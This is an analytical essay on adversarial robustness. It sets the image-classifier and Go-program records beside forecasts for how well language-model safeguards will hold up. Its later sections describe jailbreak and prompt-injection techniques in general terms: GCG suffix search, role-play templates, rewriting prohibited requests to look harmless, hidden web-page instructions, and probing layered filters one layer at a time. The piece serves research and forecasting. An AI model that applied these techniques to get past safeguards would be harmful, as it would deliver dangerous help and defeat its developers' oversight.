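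The comparison also understates the range of images people recognise. Salvatore and colleagues used the photographs in the dataset to stand for everything a person would call a cat, but people also recognise cats in drawings, silhouettes and very noisy photographs. Nobody has measured that larger set. Since people don't see cats in static, it is probably still far smaller than the set an ordinary network would label as cats.

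None of the 18 networks was trained for lower dimension, so the lower figures may be a by-product of robustness. A direct test would be to train a network for lower dimension and then attack it. Until somebody does that, the paper vividly describes how badly networks handle unfamiliar inputs, but its explanation is untested.

### What more scale would buy

To measure how much of the gap comes from limited resources, Bartoldson and colleagues trained eight sizes of WideResNet, from 6 million to 316 million weights, on 5 million to 100 million generated images. The images came from seven generator settings, which they scored by Fréchet inception distance (FID), a measure of how much a set of generated images differs from real ones. The scores ranged from 35.54 down to 1.65, where 0 means no measurable difference.

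They then fitted a formula for the loss under attack:

loss = 6.69 / N^0.24 + B / D^0.23 + E

N is the number of weights and D is the number of training images. E is the loss that remains when both are unlimited. With perfect images, B is 9.89 and E is 0.48. Worse images raise E and reduce the benefit of adding more images. A separate fit estimates accuracy as 1.2575 − 0.7496 × loss.

For the record model, with about 366 million weights, 500 million training pictures and an FID of about 1.65, the three terms come to roughly 0.059, 0.075 and 0.561. Together they predict an accuracy of 73.7%. Removing the terms one by one shows where the fit places the missing points:

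| Case | Loss | Predicted accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| The record model as trained | 0.695 | 73.7% |
| Unlimited weights and pictures, same picture quality | 0.561 | 83.7% |
| Unlimited weights and perfect pictures | 0.48 | 89.8% |

(These accuracies are for a 40-step attack that usually gives scores about a point higher than AutoAttack, so the fit slightly underestimates the record model.)

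By this account, about ten points of robust accuracy are missing because the network and its training set are finite, and another six because generated images differ slightly from real ones. This fits the view that robustness needs more data, but the exponents are so small that halving the shortfall due to network size takes 18 times as many weights, and halving the shortfall due to training set size takes 20 times as many images. Doing both multiplies the computation by more than 360.

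Scaling alone cannot realistically raise robust accuracy to the human level. Bartoldson and colleagues estimated that matching human performance of about 90% would take about 10³⁰ operations with perfect training images. That is some 700 million times what the record model used, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading graphics chips of the time.

The plateau is less certain than the computing cost. Their fits covered only a small part of that range of computation, and they assumed a formula with a floor on the loss. At 10²⁵ operations, about 7,000 times the record model's, with images from one of their better generators, that formula gives a loss of 0.61, or 80% accuracy. A more complicated formula with a floor gives 0.63, or about 79%, and a plain power law with no floor gives 0.50, or 88%. All three formulas fit the runs they trained, but their predictions differ widely for runs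 thousands of times larger.

The choice of runs matters less. The team left out small networks trained on very large sets of high-quality images, and including them raised the floor only from 0.48 to 0.49. But all the networks were WideResNets trained with one recipe, and Wu and colleagues have since reported a higher score for their transformer, which was trained on a sixth as many distinct generated images. A better recipe could change every constant in the formula.

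### Pictures that people also get wrong

A limit near 90% on robust accuracy would make sense if about a tenth of attacked pictures no longer matched their labels. Bartoldson and colleagues had three people label the 2,629 attacked pictures that fooled the record model, along with the unaltered versions. Each person's accuracy was at least 21% lower on the attacked pictures. The people averaged about 64% on these, while GPT-4 labelled 1,160 of them (44%) correctly. For 39% of the 727 pictures that the team judged invalid, most of the people made the same mistake as the model.

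The study's estimate of average human accuracy, 90.46%, is close to the 89.8% floor from the scaling formula. The agreement is suggestive, but the first figure is based on three people's judgements and the second on a long extrapolation. A somewhat different formula from the same team put the floor at about 87%.

Invalid pictures can't account for the model's shortfall against people, as the scores with and without them show:

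| | All 10,000 pictures | The 9,273 valid pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Record model | 73.71% | 79.49% |
| People, credited with the model's correct answers | 90.46% | 96.46% |
| Difference | 16.75 points | 16.97 points |

Removing the bad images raises both clean and robust accuracy by about six points and leaves the gap between them at 17 points. The bad images lower the best achievable score from 100% to around 90%, so measuring a model against 100% makes it look worse than it is. A person would still do far better than the model on the same images.

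The 17-point gap between people and the model is probably an overestimate. The labellers never saw the 7,371 pictures the model got right, and the human score would fall by 0.7 points for every 1% of those they got wrong. The attack also targeted the model, so an attacker who could search for changes that fool a particular person would lower the human score further. Bartoldson and colleagues say their figures don't measure this.

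The three people knew CIFAR-10 well and worked at their own pace. Their answers also helped decide which pictures counted as valid, and this pushes their score on those pictures towards 100%. The figure of 727 is not a fixed property of the test set either. Earlier work that the team cites found that changes built against robust networks fool people more easily than those built against ordinary ones, so attacks on a more robust model might spoil more pictures.

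### Which explanations reach beyond images

Invalid pictures result from applying an arbitrary pixel budget to very small pictures. The 54-step distance between classes is also specific to pixels, and the 90% plateau and the 10³⁰-operation requirement come from one family of networks on one dataset. None of these figures can be applied to another kind of model.

The proofs by Schmidt and colleagues and Tsipras and colleagues assume an attacker who can slightly change thousands of input values at once. The black-and-white case shows that the penalty can vanish when inputs take only a few values, because rounding can undo small changes. Rounding is no defence when an attacker can replace parts of the input outright, and in that setting the theorems neither establish a penalty nor rule one out.

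The argument of Ilyas and colleagues also applies outside images, because any model trained only to predict well will use any pattern that helps it predict, whether or not people would recognise that pattern as a reason. Salvatore and colleagues expect their own account to hold for language models too, because gibberish can make a language model confident about its next word. They measured only image models, however.

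The failure to generalise is the best-supported explanation, and it could affect any model trained to resist attacks. The 2018 CIFAR-10 network resisted nearly every attack on its training images but fewer than half of the attacks on new ones. A language model trained to refuse known jailbreaks could fail on unfamiliar requests in the same way, and its developers would see this only if they tested it on attacks that were not in its training.

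## Which base rates the record gives

In his talk *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, Carlini used the image record to warn researchers who try to make AI systems reliably do what their developers intend. Over nine thousand papers had brought very limited progress on a problem that was easy to state and check. Preventing a language model from ever explaining how to build a bomb also requires preparing for the worst possible input, and it is harder because nobody can write down a function that equals 1 whenever a text explains how to build a bomb and 0 otherwise. A similar amount of work therefore probably won't solve it.

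Carlini advised choosing a problem that doesn't contain the adversarial-example problem, because anyone who picks one that does is "going to lose". He thought adversarial robustness mattered even without malicious users, because a model is unlikely to deceive people by chance if someone trying hard can't make it do so.

"Very limited progress" is too vague to forecast from, so forecasters would replace it with a base rate. To judge whether a builder will finish on time, a homeowner could study the plans or check how many of the builder's last twenty jobs finished on time. If five did, the base rate is 25%. The twenty jobs are the reference class, and a different class, such as every kitchen job in town, might give a different rate.

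The image-classifier record gives at least three base rates: how often a published defence holds up, how fast the best score rises, and how far below ordinary accuracy the best defence ends up.

### How often a published defence holds up

The three re-evaluation studies of 2017, 2018 and 2020 covered 32 defences and detectors, and only two gave the protection their papers had claimed. Laplace's rule turns such counts into a forecast. If s of n past cases succeeded, it puts the chance that the next one succeeds at

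(s + 1) / (n + 2)

Laplace's rule of succession starts by treating every success rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely, then updates on the cases. With no cases, it gives the next defence a 1/2 chance of working. After 13 failures, the chance falls to 1/15, or about 7%, which is more sensible than concluding that a fourteenth defence could not work.

| Study | Defences tested | Claim held | Laplace's estimate for the next one |
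|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini and Wagner, 2017 | 10 | 0 | 8% |
| Athalye and colleagues, 2018 | 9 | 2 | 27% |
| Tramèr and colleagues, 2020 | 13 | 0 | 7% |
| All three | 32 | 2 | 9% |

The 9% is probably too low, because attackers choose their targets and may prefer those that look weak. Carlini said in a podcast interview, Cognitive Revolution's *The Adversarial Mind*, that papers he co-wrote had probably broken more image defences than everyone else's papers combined. Much of the record therefore depends on which defences one small group chose to attack. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues, 2025) reports that adaptive attacks have beaten over 50 defences, but that total gives no rate without a count of the defences that held.

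The 2018 count by Athalye and colleagues avoids this problem because it covers every eligible defence at one conference. It is the best correction available, and it triples the estimate to 27%. With only nine cases, the uncertainty is wide, and under the assumptions behind Laplace's rule there is a 90% probability that the true rate is between 9% and 51%.

The rule also treats the cases as interchangeable, but they differed in kind. The seven defences that failed in 2018 all relied on gradient masking, so they were closer to one repeated mistake than to seven separate findings. The two that held both used adversarial training. A forecaster should therefore expect a new defence's reported figure to hold if the defence is plain adversarial training, and to collapse if it uses a new mechanism that happens to defeat gradient attacks.

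RobustBench gives a rough check on the years after testing improved. In April 2026 its CIFAR-10 list had 98 defended models, and people had found attacks that lowered the AutoAttack score by more than a point for only four of them. Most of the models have probably never faced an attack designed for them, so more of the scores are likely too high. Of the five models with the highest AutoAttack scores, which people had the most reason to examine, three lost between two and seven points under a better attack. Two of those three used MeanSparse. A defence whose score overstates its robustness tends to rise to the top of a ranking, so a new record deserves more suspicion than an ordinary entry.

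### How fast the best score rises

A straight line through the yearly records would eventually pass 100%, so Carlini plotted them on a logit scale. The logit of an accuracy p is ln(p / (1 − p)), the natural logarithm of the odds of a correct answer. The odds are about 0.8 to 1 at 44% accuracy, 2.8 to 1 at 73.7%, 9 to 1 at 90%, and 99 to 1 at 99%. A straight line on this scale means the odds grow by the same factor every year.

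Carlini said the scores known in 2020 had made him fairly optimistic, because a line through them pointed to about 90% by the time of his talk. Instead, the scores levelled off. The table repeats the exercise with the record at the end of each year, using the leaderboard's publication dates. The record was 44.04% in 2018, 65.87% in 2020 and 73.71% in 2024.

| Years fitted | Yearly growth in the odds | Line reaches 90% | Line reaches 99% |
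|---|---|---|---|
| 2018–2020 | 57% | 2023 | 2029 |
| 2018–2024 | 19% | 2030 | 2044 |
| 2020–2024 | 10% | 2037 | 2062 |

The line from 2018 to 2020 predicts 92% for 2024, 19 points too high. It is based on three points, the lowest of which was the method's starting point. Whichever line one prefers, this failure is a reason to think any date in the table could be off by many years. Adding the 74.97% that Wu and colleagues reported in 2025 barely changes the dates. The full line then reaches 90% in 2031 and the line from 2020 reaches it in 2036.

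The trend lines also assume that whatever drove past gains will continue, but more computation can't keep producing such gains for long. Bartoldson and colleagues estimated that reaching about 90% by scaling alone would take some 700 million times the computation behind the 2024 record. Training runs would have to grow about thirtyfold every year to get there by 2030, or about fivefold every year to get there by 2037. The runs behind the 2023 and 2024 records differed by a factor of seven, so fivefold growth is possible for a year or two, but nobody is likely to sustain it for thirteen years to classify tiny images. The trend will therefore hold only if training methods or image generators improve, and past scores are not enough to predict whether they will.

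The projected dates for reaching 99% are even less meaningful, because attacks within the budget change some pictures so much that they no longer fit their labels, even to people. A better target is human accuracy on the pictures that still fit, where the record model scores 79.49% and people score at most about 96.46%. If the odds of a correct answer on those pictures grow as fast as on the whole test set, models would match people about 11 years after 2024 at 19% growth a year, or about 20 years after at 10%.

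### How far below ordinary accuracy the best defence ends

The record model's accuracy under attack is 73.71%, which is 20 points below its own accuracy on clean images. It is also 26 points below the clean accuracy of the best ordinary classifier, which makes about a fiftieth as many errors as the record model does under attack. After a decade of work, the best defence was far better than none but still well short of normal accuracy.

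How bad 70% robust accuracy is depends on whether the attacker needs a particular picture to be misclassified. In the interview, Carlini described this accuracy as "try 4 times and probably 1 of them works". He is right if any of four different pictures will do, because the chance that at least one attack succeeds is 1 − 0.7⁴, or 76%. His description doesn't apply to four attempts on the same picture, because a picture that withstood the strongest known attack once will probably withstand it again.

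The robustness needed for security therefore rises quickly with the number of targets. A defender who wants at least an even chance of stopping all of 100 independent attempts needs a 99.3% chance of stopping each one, which is far higher than anything in the image record.

### Objections to forecasting from these rates

Misclassifying a photo of a cat harmed nobody, so companies had little reason to pay for a solution, and spending was certainly small. All the experiments by Bartoldson and colleagues, which included hundreds of training runs, took somewhat over 10²² operations, roughly as many as one training run for a small 2023 language model. If safeguards on commercial language models attract far more money and talent, the rate of progress in image classifiers may be a poor guide to how quickly those safeguards improve.

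Money explains less of the survival rate, because the designers of the failed defences could have checked them properly at little cost. In the interview, Carlini recalled breaking a defence from a leading security conference in "an hour or 2" by going through a list of failures he had seen before until one matched.

Schwinn and colleagues make a different objection, attributing the lack of progress largely to the field's goals. They argue that researchers competed to raise benchmark numbers without rigorous testing, and so produced a stream of improvised defences that seemed to work only because their weaknesses were hard to see. Later evaluations exposed the flaws in most of them, often with attacks that already existed when the defences were published. If this is right, many of the nine thousand papers added almost nothing, and the record reflects badly directed effort more than the difficulty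 of the problem.

Part of this explanation doesn't fit the dates. AutoAttack and RobustBench gave researchers the common tests that Schwinn and colleagues ask for in 2020, yet growth in the odds fell from 57% a year before then to 10% a year afterwards. The better tests needn't have caused the slowdown, since earlier researchers had presumably taken the easy gains, but they didn't produce fast progress either. Poor evaluation explains why so many defences failed, but it does little to explain why the good ones improved so slowly.

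Schwinn and colleagues expect research on language models to repeat these mistakes in a worse form. Researchers disagree about what counts as a harmful answer, and many test companies' private models, which can change without notice. Re-testing is also likely to be rarer, because the models are expensive to run and the automatic attacks are weak, so few outsiders will have the resources or the incentive to do it. A safeguard that fails only under a good attack could then keep its reputation much longer than a weak image defence did.

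Schwinn and colleagues propose working on smaller problems with answers that a program can check. A researcher could train a model to withhold a secret key unless it receives one particular hidden input, then measure how well an attack finds such an input. Because the researcher knows that a successful attack exists, a failure to find it shows a weakness in the attack method. This would give language-model research a kind of check that image research had. The main drawback, they concede, is that solving a toy problem can create false confidence. Image defences that did well against small pixel changes, for example, could still fail against simple changes of colour or weather.

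Many people object that the attacker in the standard test is too powerful, and Carlini conceded that they may be right. The assumption matters a lot, since Mądry and colleagues' 2017 model was nearly twice as accurate against attacks built on another network as against attacks that used its own gradients. Schwinn and colleagues give two reasons why researchers assumed the stronger attacker. The strongest attack gives the most accurate measurement, and a system that relies on a secret design stops being safe when the design leaks. These are good reasons for a research benchmark, but they don't make 73.71% a forecast of how often a real attacker with limited access would fail. The objection therefore weakens the level more than it weakens the other base rates.

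Finally, a benchmark counts as one case, however many papers use it. CIFAR-100 and ImageNet add little independent evidence because the same people used the same methods on them. A better check would use a different task, a different kind of attack, and an attacker with less access.

### Superhuman Go programs

KataGo, the strongest open-source program for the board game Go, plays far better than any person. It combines a neural network with a search through possible continuations. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) introduced a program trained only to beat KataGo. It lures KataGo into building a ring of connected stones around a small enemy group. KataGo wrongly evaluates the ring as safe, and the attacking program captures it. The attacking program is otherwise so weak that amateurs can beat it. One of the paper's authors learned the technique and beat several superhuman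 programs without a computer's help.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested whether this weakness could be fixed. They expected Go to favour the defender. KataGo already plays better than any human, the attacker can make only legal moves, and playing well already requires resisting an opponent, so making the program robust shouldn't weaken its ordinary play. The defender also has a clear first attack to defend against, which people can learn to avoid after a short explanation. The attacker could run KataGo's network on any position but couldn't read its weights or compute gradients through it.

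KataGo's developer had already tried one defence. From December 2022, 0.08% of KataGo's self-play training games began from hand-made positions containing such rings, and the share later grew to a few tenths of a percent. Tseng and colleagues tried two more. They ran nine rounds in which an attacker learned to beat KataGo and KataGo then learned to beat that attacker. They also replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which builds up its view of the board from small neighbourhoods, with a vision transformer, in case the convolutional design caused the blind spot.

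Each table row gives the win rate of a newly trained attacker against a defended program.

| Defence | Attacker's win rate | Visits per move by the defended program |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-made positions, December 2023 version | 91% | 512 |
| Hand-made positions, May 2024 version | 56% | 65,536 |
| Nine rounds, attacker from the same series | 42% | 65,536 |
| Nine rounds, attacker trained separately | 81% | 512 |
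| Vision transformer | 78% | 65,536 |

The 91% came from an entirely different trick, in which KataGo gives away two stones for no reason and then cannot recapture because the rules forbid it. The other attackers used variations on the ring. People find these variations about equally easy to handle, but a program that had learned to resist one often lost to another.

These defences helped. The separately trained attacker that won 81% of games at 512 visits won only 4% at 4,096 visits, where the original attacker had won 97% against an undefended KataGo. But attackers still took little computation to train. The one that won 91% took 6% of the computation used to train the program it beat, and the one that won 81% took less than 5%.

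Tseng and colleagues also found that resisting any fixed attack was easy. After the nine rounds, the defended program lost only a few percent of its games to the attackers it had trained against. During training, finding new attacks took 18 times as much computation as learning to resist them. They suggest that a large enough collection of attacks might eventually close the gap, if finding attacks took less computation.

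The Go result avoids two of the objections, because it doesn't depend on pixel budgets and the attackers didn't need the program's weights, although they could query it as often as they liked. But it isn't fully independent of the image-classification record, since both involve neural networks and adversarial training. Tseng and colleagues also tested only three defences, two of which they chose themselves. They name several others that they didn't try, including training against a varied population of opponents and updating the program while someone is attacking it.

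### Cryptography, and the choice of reference class

Defenders have won in one field of security that Carlini pointed to in the interview, symmetric cryptography, where the sender and receiver share one secret key. Its standard cipher, AES, has no general proof of security. Designers built something that seemed sensible, attacked it, changed whatever had failed, and repeated this for about twenty years. They can prove that certain known kinds of attack won't work on AES, and the best people in the field have tried for decades to find other attacks that do work and failed.

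Cryptographers also react to weaknesses long before anyone could exploit them. A 128-bit key has 2¹²⁸ possible values, and cryptographers would call the cipher broken if someone could find the key in 2¹²⁷ steps, although nobody could carry out that many. The best image classifiers have no such margin, because attacks that beat them are already practical.

Carlini doubted that machine learning could easily copy the cryptographers' method, because a model has to be useful first, while a cipher only has to be secure and is built from much simpler parts. He called analogies between fields "fraught". The nine rounds in Go are a small trial of the method, and repairs made against one attack worked poorly against the next.

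Cryptography also shows that most designs can fail in a field that eventually succeeds. Its researchers spent some thirty years breaking ciphers before they had one that withstood attack. A low survival rate is therefore a good reason to doubt the next defence somebody announces, but a much weaker reason to think that no defence will ever work.

The most useful reference class for forecasting language-model safeguards is probably trained neural networks facing someone who deliberately searches for inputs that make them fail. This includes the image classifiers and the Go programs but excludes ciphers, whose designers understand and choose every part. Within that class, a new kind of defence that only its designers have tested has perhaps a one in ten to one in four chance of performing as claimed. A forecast of slow improvement has weaker support, because the only long series of scores comes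 from CIFAR-10.

Carlini's forecast in the interview was similar. His median prediction was that models will stay about as vulnerable as they are now, and that developers will have to build systems that tolerate the models' mistakes, much as companies require a second person to approve code changes. He said a clever idea, perhaps involving models that reason before answering, could still make models robust within a couple of years, since every other part of the field had progressed much faster than he expected.

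## How language-model safeguards differ from image classifiers

Language models belong in the same reference class as image classifiers and Go programs, but defending a chatbot differs from defending a CIFAR-10 classifier. Attackers can type anything they like, and nobody has an exact definition of a harmful answer. However, the company running the chatbot can refuse requests, keep the model's weights secret, monitor users and repair the system after an attack. The standard image test doesn't count any of these defenses.

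### Prompts without a budget

Someone attacking an image classifier has to stay close to the original picture because the correct label depends on the picture. If the attacker edits a picture of a cat until it shows a dog, the classifier is right to answer "dog". Someone attacking a language model can use any prompt that works, because bomb-making instructions are harmful whatever prompt produced them. Attackers have used role-play, social pressure, strings of gibberish and very long prompts.

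Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position: Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress* that attacks on language models are harder to define, prevent and measure than attacks on image classifiers. One reason they give is the lack of a perturbation budget. Carlini and Tramèr, who broke many of the image defences, are two of the paper's four authors, so it develops Carlini's argument more than it independently confirms it.

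The two best image defences depend on a defined limit to how much an attacker can change an image. Adversarial training searches the permitted changes for the worst one, and a certificate covers all of them. Language models have no equivalent set of permitted prompts, so developers can train only against attacks they know or can generate. Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024) found in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* that such training protects against some new attacks but not others. They trained text classifiers of different sizes to resist a short adversarial string at the end of a text. The training also protected classifiers of every size against strings found by a weaker search method. The larger classifiers kept most of their resistance when the string was placed 90% of the way through the text, but no classifier reliably resisted it at the beginning.

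This difference lowers the forecast, probably more than any other. Some researchers argue that the field only looks stuck because it has moved from toy problems to real ones. They say it could have limited text attacks too, for example to a string of fixed length, but chose to face unrestricted attackers instead. Rando and colleagues agree that real vulnerabilities are worth studying, but they think a field that can't solve carefully defined problems has little hope of solving vague ones.

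### No exact definition of harm

Researchers can check an attack on an image classifier by comparing two labels. Early jailbreak studies searched the model's answer for set phrases, and most researchers now ask another language model to judge whether the answer is harmful. Rando and colleagues point out that these judges often count any answer that isn't a refusal as a successful attack, even if it is useless, which makes a safeguard look worse than it is. If a defence filters answers with a model much like the judge, it will score almost perfectly, because the judge misses the same harmful answers as the filter. Mistakes in judging text can therefore make a defence look better or worse than it is, whereas mistakes in testing image defences nearly always made them look better.

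Attackers can also exploit this vagueness. In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) had a program rewrite prohibited requests until OpenAI's models answered them. The program turned a question about concealing dangerous plans into a request for an "educational comparison" of privacy tools. Answering the new request arguably breaks no rule, but it would still help someone conceal such plans. The OpenAI team blamed such successes on a mismatch between the judge and the models' policies and didn't count them as a failure of robustness, though the attacker still gets the information.

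Some researchers think defending a language model is easier in one respect. A classifier has to label guacamole as guacamole and never label a cat as guacamole, whereas a chatbot only has to avoid explaining how to make explosives, whatever the context. Rando and colleagues reply that an attacker can split a harmful request into harmless questions, so it is hard even to define what the chatbot must refuse. Without that definition, safeguards are less likely to keep dangerous help from a determined person, and published attack success rates are less reliable than those for images.

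### Text is hard to search

Carlini thought text might be easier to defend than images because it gives an attacker fewer dimensions. There are about 10⁹⁴ possible strings of 20 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000, compared with about 10³⁷⁸⁰ permitted variants of a CIFAR-10 image. The defender loses this advantage with longer prompts, since a prompt of about 800 tokens has as many possible versions as the image.

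It probably matters more that tokens are discrete. An image attack can move a pixel slightly in the direction of the gradient, but a text attack has to swap one whole token for another. The gradient attack GCG starts with 20 exclamation marks after the request, uses the gradient to list promising replacements for each one, tries 128 of them, and keeps whichever makes the model most likely to begin its reply with "Sure, here is". Rando and colleagues describe this kind of search as close to random guessing, and people still find better attacks by hand.

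Weak automated search hinders attackers who rely on it, but it also weakens tests of the defence. Image researchers could expose false robustness claims because projected gradient descent was a strong attack that took little compute. Text has no equivalent, so a safeguard that resists every automated attack may still fail against a clever person. Reported robustness is therefore an even looser upper bound on true robustness than it was for images.

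Zaremba and colleagues tested what happens without this obstacle. They let the attacker choose the lists of numbers that represent tokens inside the model, instead of choosing tokens, so that gradients worked as they do on pictures. With no limit on those numbers, a few such "soft tokens" soon succeeded nearly every time. The test was deliberately unrealistic, since ordinary users can't do this, but it suggests that the models are about as fragile as image classifiers and that their protection comes from the text interface. Models that also read pictures lose some of that protection. Zaremba and colleagues cite a case in which researchers altered pictures, within a budget of 16/255, to fool Google's Bard. The same pictures fooled OpenAI's GPT-4V 45% of the time.

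### Refusals, secret weights and watched accounts

A robust classifier has to label an attacked picture correctly, while a safeguard only has to detect that something is wrong and block the request. Image researchers also tried detecting attacks without having to label the pictures correctly, which should be easier, but none of the ten detectors that Carlini and Wagner studied in 2017 gave the protection its designers had claimed.

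A filter that blocks harmful requests also blocks some harmless ones. Suppose one request in 10,000 is harmful, and a filter catches all of those but has a false-positive rate of 0.1%. Out of a million requests, it blocks 100 harmful ones and about 1,000 harmless ones. A company with many customers therefore can't refuse every request that raises a slight doubt. Studies don't always measure these wrongful refusals. *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses* (2026) found that adding a reminder to the prompt cut attack success from 50% to 10% on one small model and from 45% to 5% on another. It tried only 20 attack prompts per model and didn't measure how often the reminder made the models refuse harmless requests. The option to refuse is a reason to expect more from language-model safeguards than from image classifiers, but a weaker one than it first seems.

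Mądry and colleagues' tests showed that keeping the weights secret made a large difference for images. *Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026) found something similar for gradient attacks on text. Strings built on another open model got past Qwen3-8B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, 15% of the time, while attacking a smaller model of the same family directly worked 36% of the time. But the attacks that worked best on that smaller model didn't use its weights. Fixed templates, such as role-play or an encoded request, succeeded 86% of the time within ten tries, and rewriting by a second language model succeeded 98% of the time. The gradient attack ran for only ten steps, so a longer run would have narrowed the gap. Still, hiding the weights blocks direct gradient attacks, which matter most for images but may matter least for text.

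If a company publishes a model's weights, an attacker can remove the refusals by further training, and the company can't monitor the attempts.

A company that runs the model itself can count failed attempts and close accounts. When 40 people attacked OpenAI's o1-preview for Zaremba and colleagues, they needed 22.6 attempts per success at its most resistant setting. If every attempt had the same independent chance and the company closed an account after five attempts, about 20% of accounts would produce a success before closing, so an attacker would need about five accounts per success. This is an advantage over the image test, where AutoAttack may query the classifier thousands of times about one picture without penalty. The advantage shrinks if new accounts are cheap, if failed attempts look innocent, or if the attacker can practise on an open model first.

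The company running a language model can also patch a weakness once it finds one, whereas a published image defence stays as it was. In a post on ICLR Blogposts, Rando writes that patches don't fix the underlying weakness, so a small change to an old attack often works again. Tseng and colleagues saw the same pattern in Go-playing AI. Patching shortens the time an attack works but doesn't make the next one much harder to find.

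Further training can also undo earlier protection. Ehghaghi and colleagues tested Tulu 3, an open model with published copies from each stage of its training. Template attacks succeeded 50% of the time against the copy from an early stage of instruction training, 67% after the next stage, and 90% after the last.

### Two layers

Many chatbots have several safeguards in a row, such as a filter on the prompt, training to refuse, and a filter on the answer. An attack has to get past all of them.

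Suppose two layers each let through 10% of attacks. If their failures are independent, 1% of attacks get past both. If they miss exactly the same attacks, the second layer adds nothing and 10% get through. For two layers that each miss a share p, with a correlation r between their failures, the share that gets past both is

p² + r × p × (1 − p)

| Correlation between failures | Each layer misses 10% | Each layer misses 1% |
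|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 1% | 0.01% |
| 0.1 | 1.9% | 0.11% |
| 0.3 | 3.7% | 0.31% |
| 0.5 | 5.5% | 0.51% |
| 1 (identical) | 10% | 1% |

If two layers each miss 10% of attacks, a correlation of 0.3 between their misses lets through almost four times as many attacks as independent misses would. If each layer misses 1%, it lets through 31 times as many. With that correlation, nearly all the attacks that get past two good layers do so because the layers share a weakness. Some correlation is likely, since developers often build a filter from a language model similar to the one it protects and train both on the same known attacks.

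The formula also assumes that the attacker picks attacks without learning from the results. Suppose one part of a prompt defeats the first layer and another part defeats the second, and the attacker can tell which layer blocked each attempt. Each layer takes about ten attempts to beat, so the attacker needs about 20 in total, rather than the 100 expected if the layers were independent. A company can partly prevent this by giving the same refusal whichever layer blocked the prompt.

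Rando and colleagues grant that layered systems have clearly protected users. But they object that a complicated, secret system is very hard for outsiders to test, and that preventing such tests has led to serious security failures elsewhere. Image classifiers offer only a loose parallel to layered systems. Two of the defences that Tramèr and colleagues broke in 2020 combined several networks, but all the networks in each defence did the same task. Layers justify a more optimistic forecast for language-model safeguards, and how much more optimistic depends on how often the layers fail together.

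### Whether larger models are harder to attack

Larger image classifiers became more robust mainly when they also had far more training images. Howe and colleagues, most of them at the research organisation FAR.AI, ran the most systematic test of whether size improves robustness for text. They trained models from two families, Pythia (about 8 million to 12 billion weights) and Qwen2.5 (0.5 to 14 billion), to classify text in tasks such as spotting spam or deciding which of two words is longer. The attacks added a short string to each text (ten tokens for GCG), and the researchers measured how many correctly classified texts the models then misclassified.

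Increasing model size alone improved robustness on some tasks but not others. On film reviews, the GCG attack flipped the classification of almost all texts for the smallest Pythia model and under 20% for the largest. On spam, a model with 6.7 billion weights was easier to attack than one with 124 million, and on the word-length task, size made no difference.

Adversarial training made models of every size more robust. Each round trained the model on 1,000 texts, some of them adversarial. Five rounds cut the attack success rate on several tasks from above 90% to below 20%, and more rounds cut it below 5%. For the record CIFAR-10 model, an attack overturns 21% of correct answers. This comparison makes the text models look more robust than they are, because GCG is much worse at finding successful attacks than the image attacks are. Larger models needed fewer rounds but more computation than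 small ones to reach the same robustness.

Howe and colleagues then found that, for a model of fixed size, doubling the computation used for adversarial training less than doubled the computation an attacker needed to keep a 2% success rate. If attack computation grew as the 0.6th power of defence computation, for example, it would rise by a factor of only 1.5. The attacker therefore gains when both sides double their computation. Larger models shifted the balance towards the defender, and if that trend continued, attacking would eventually take more computation than defending. This is an extrapolation from models that are small by today's standards.

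Newer studies also give mixed results on whether larger models are more robust. *Bigger Is Safer* (2026) compared 21 models and found that larger capacity made them more tolerant of altered examples in their prompts, though less so in very deep models. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) tested three reward models, which score other models' answers, and found that the one with 3 billion weights was generally more robust than those with 1 billion and 8 billion. In *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses*, attacks tended to succeed less often on larger models, but with only seven models the trend could easily be chance (p = 0.12). Newer versions aren't always more robust either, as *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) found for three Anthropic models.

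Ehghaghi and colleagues measured how much computation an attacker needs to succeed on half of prohibited requests. The table shows their results for three sizes of Qwen2.5, in trillions of operations per request, and the share of requests on which the attack succeeded within ten steps.

| Weights | Gradient attack, cost | Gradient attack, success | Templates, cost | Templates, success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
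| 0.5 billion | 20.0 | 99% | 8.2 | 99% |
| 3 billion | 173.7 | 81% | 13.4 | 98% |
| 7 billion | 399.7 | 73% | 22.8 | 94% |

The gradient attack takes 20 times as much compute on the largest model as on the smallest, but the largest has 14 times as many weights, so each step takes about 14 times as much compute. Most of the increase therefore comes from running a bigger model, and only a little from the model being harder to fool. Templates still worked on 94% of requests. On present evidence, making a model larger without training it against attacks barely changes the forecast.

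### Longer reasoning

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and their developers can let them write more. Without doing any adversarial training, Zaremba and colleagues tested whether longer reasoning makes o1-preview and o1-mini, two early OpenAI reasoning models, harder to attack. In one task, the model had to solve an arithmetic problem and ignore any text between two markers, where the attacker placed text meant to make it answer 42. In another, the attacker hid instructions in a web page to make the model output "COMPROMISED". In most of these tests, the attack success rate fell towards zero as the models reasoned for longer.

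Longer reasoning helped less against requests to break a content policy. A program that rewrote prohibited requests needed only a few attempts however long the model reasoned. But OpenAI's 40 human attackers, who didn't know which reasoning level they faced, found the higher levels harder to break.

| Reasoning level | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average attempts per success | 11.0 | 16.8 | 15.6 | 15.9 | 22.6 |
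| Success of prompts found at other levels | 36% | 30% | 21% | 20% | 19% |

The highest level of reasoning doubled the attackers' work but did not stop them. Each average is based on only 20 successful prompts, so the differences between neighbouring levels mean little.

Zaremba and colleagues compare the model to a judge who applies a law. More time to think makes the judge more reliable, but it can't clarify a vague law, and policies on harmful content are often vague.

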